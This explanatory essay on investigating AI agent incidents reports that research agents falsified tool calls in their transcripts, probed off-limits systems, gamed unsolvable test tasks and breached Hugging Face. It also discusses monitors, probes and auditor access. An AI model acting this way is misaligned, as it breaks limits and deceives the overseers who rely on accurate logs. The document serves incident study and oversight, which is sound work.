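An explanation based on a record is reliable only if the record is accurate. In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents had falsified tool calls, so the transcript differed from what had happened. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to recognise. The researchers also looked for subtler ones and found none, but those would by design be harder to detect, and the researchers' first search for deception had missed even the obvious ones.

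OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues state that the transcripts they received contained tool outputs that agents had altered. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than those transcripts. Or OpenAI may mean only that no agent managed to rewrite a log entry after the event, and Wijk and colleagues found no case of that either. Anyone relying on these logs would need to know which explanation is correct.

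The signatures and hashes in the Minimal Explanation Packet wouldn't solve this problem, because these entries were already false when the software stored them. A better safeguard for the shop would be the payment provider's own record, which the agent cannot alter.

### Causes outside the transcripts

OpenAI looked for causes in the design of the test and in the models' training. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents also took part more often when OpenAI let them reason more. Tasks they could not solve and ample room to reason probably together led the agents to look for other ways to pass.

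OpenAI also reviewed reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of earlier runs. It found that in one training run that contributed to the research model, agents had increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment, and training had sometimes rewarded them for it. An investigator could not have discovered this from the July transcripts.

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during these tasks. In preliminary experiments, the tendency could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the harness and system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Deployers can use this kind of counterfactual because they can choose the harness and prompt. But the experiments changed both together, so we can't tell which one mattered.

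Wijk and colleagues could not run such experiments on the research model because they had no access to it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had none either. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. One researcher suggested to them that the agents had followed requests on the board because training had taught them to collaborate. OpenAI's report makes a similar argument, but the outside investigators could not confirm it.

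OpenAI also asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues describe a formal period that began on 26 June, though almost all their data came from 7 July or later. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a full investigation should cover, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. METR acknowledges that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

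### Storing activations or recomputing them

Both investigations of the Hugging Face incident relied on text. Anyone who wants to examine a model's internals after an incident needs activations as well, and these take up far more space. Take a model with 60 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer, stored at 2 bytes each. For every token, the residual stream takes up

$$60 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 = 983{,}040 \text{ bytes},$$

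or about 1 MB. The table shows what this means for one context of 50,000 tokens.

| What the company keeps | Size |
|---|---|
| The tokens themselves, at 4 bytes each | 0.2 MB |
| All layers, at 20 decision points only | 20 MB |
| One layer, at every token | 0.8 GB |
| All layers, at every token | 49 GB |

Saving the activations at every position of a two-million-token transcript would take about 2 TB, and 1,300 such transcripts would take about 2.6 PB. Saving activations only at the decision points would take little storage, but an investigator could not use them to trace a memory note's influence back through earlier positions.

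The alternative is to save the model version and the exact tokens, including those the agent wrote. An investigator can then feed the saved tokens back through the model and recompute every activation without having to generate the agent's output again. This doesn't require the sampling settings or the state of the random number generator, but a rerun that keeps the agent's sampling randomness the same does.

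Recomputation fails if nobody keeps the weights. Companies retire models, and a rejected loan applicant may complain long after the bank has moved to a new version. Within weeks, the main model was already unavailable to the Hugging Face investigators.

Even with the same weights, the recomputed numbers may differ slightly from the originals, because processors round as they add up long lists of numbers and the order of the additions can vary between runs or machines. If $\Delta$ was 3 in the original run and 2.99 in the recomputation, the difference doesn't matter. But if $\Delta$ was originally 0.01, a similar change might make the recomputed model favour tracking the parcel. Feeding in the saved tokens at least prevents such a difference from changing the rest of the text. The experiment with odd numbers suggests that some behaviours are sensitive enough for these small differences to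 matter.

The log must also contain what the model read at each step, which Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't clearly require. If the harness shortened older messages to save space, a full record of the conversation differs from the model's input. Wijk and colleagues estimate that when the agents' computing environments reset, the transcripts lost 3% to 4% of what the agents had done since finding the board. Changes to the tools are a smaller problem because the saved text already contains the old results, but they interfere with a rerun that continues past the decision point.

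### Reading activations while the agent works

A company can avoid storing activations by running a probe on them as the agent works and saving only the result. A linear probe on this model needs about 8,192 multiplications per token. If the model has the usual proportions, its layers need about 48 billion, so the probe adds less than one five-millionth to the computation. A natural language autoencoder needs far more computation, at about 500 tokens per description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that describing every token of a production training run this way is infeasible, but that linear probes or sparse autoencoders might scale.

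The disadvantage is that a probe detects only what it was trained to detect. If the shop had a probe for angry customers and a memory note caused the agent's action, the saved readings wouldn't help explain it.

False alarms are likely to be a bigger burden than the computation. In an invented example, a shop's agent makes 100,000 tool calls, of which 100 are unwarranted refunds, and a probe catches 90% of these refunds while wrongly flagging 1% of the other calls. The shop would get 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so about one alert in twelve would be right. Tatsat and Shater's probe for whether a tool is needed had a false-alarm rate of about 23%, which would be unmanageable at this scale.

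OpenAI says that after the incident it expanded the monitors that examine the agents' reasoning and actions. It reports that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Codex also has an "auto-review" mode, in which another model checks tool calls that need special permission before they run. In preliminary tests, this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. These results are encouraging, but a deployer also needs to know how often the same monitors interrupt harmless work.

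### Who can investigate what

The options depend on who holds the weights, the records and the tools.

| | Developer | Deployer with open weights | Deployer using an API | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the agent's record | What reaches its servers | Yes | Yes, perhaps without raw reasoning | If someone provides it |
| Rerun with a changed context | Yes, but may lack the deployer's tools | Yes | While the model version is available | With access to the model and tools |
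| Read or change activations | Yes | Yes | No | By agreement, or if the weights are open |
| Keep the weights | Yes | Yes | No | Only if they are open |
| Search the training data | Yes | Only if published | No | By agreement, or if published |

If the shop uses a model through an API, the evidence about its refund is split between two companies. The shop has the memory note, the order system and the customer's later messages, while the model's developer has the weights. The shop can do the reruns itself, but to find out which layers carried the note's influence, it would have to send the developer the exact context and persuade it to investigate.

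A deployer with open weights can do both if it has the expertise and suitable tools. The reinforcement learning stage alone of training a natural language autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors (576 processor-hours). Anthropic has released trained autoencoders for some popular open models, so a deployer using one of those models would not have to train its own.

An outside auditor has whatever access the company grants. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues unredacted transcripts and let them question nine researchers, but they could not search its systems directly, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they call the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report objected to the terms and asked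 for the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has in accident investigations, required by law if necessary.

The terms did affect the findings. On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of data, but OpenAI chose to go ahead without it because assembling it would take substantial time. When the investigators received a much fuller set of transcripts on their third visit, in mid-August, they discovered that agents had falsified tool calls.
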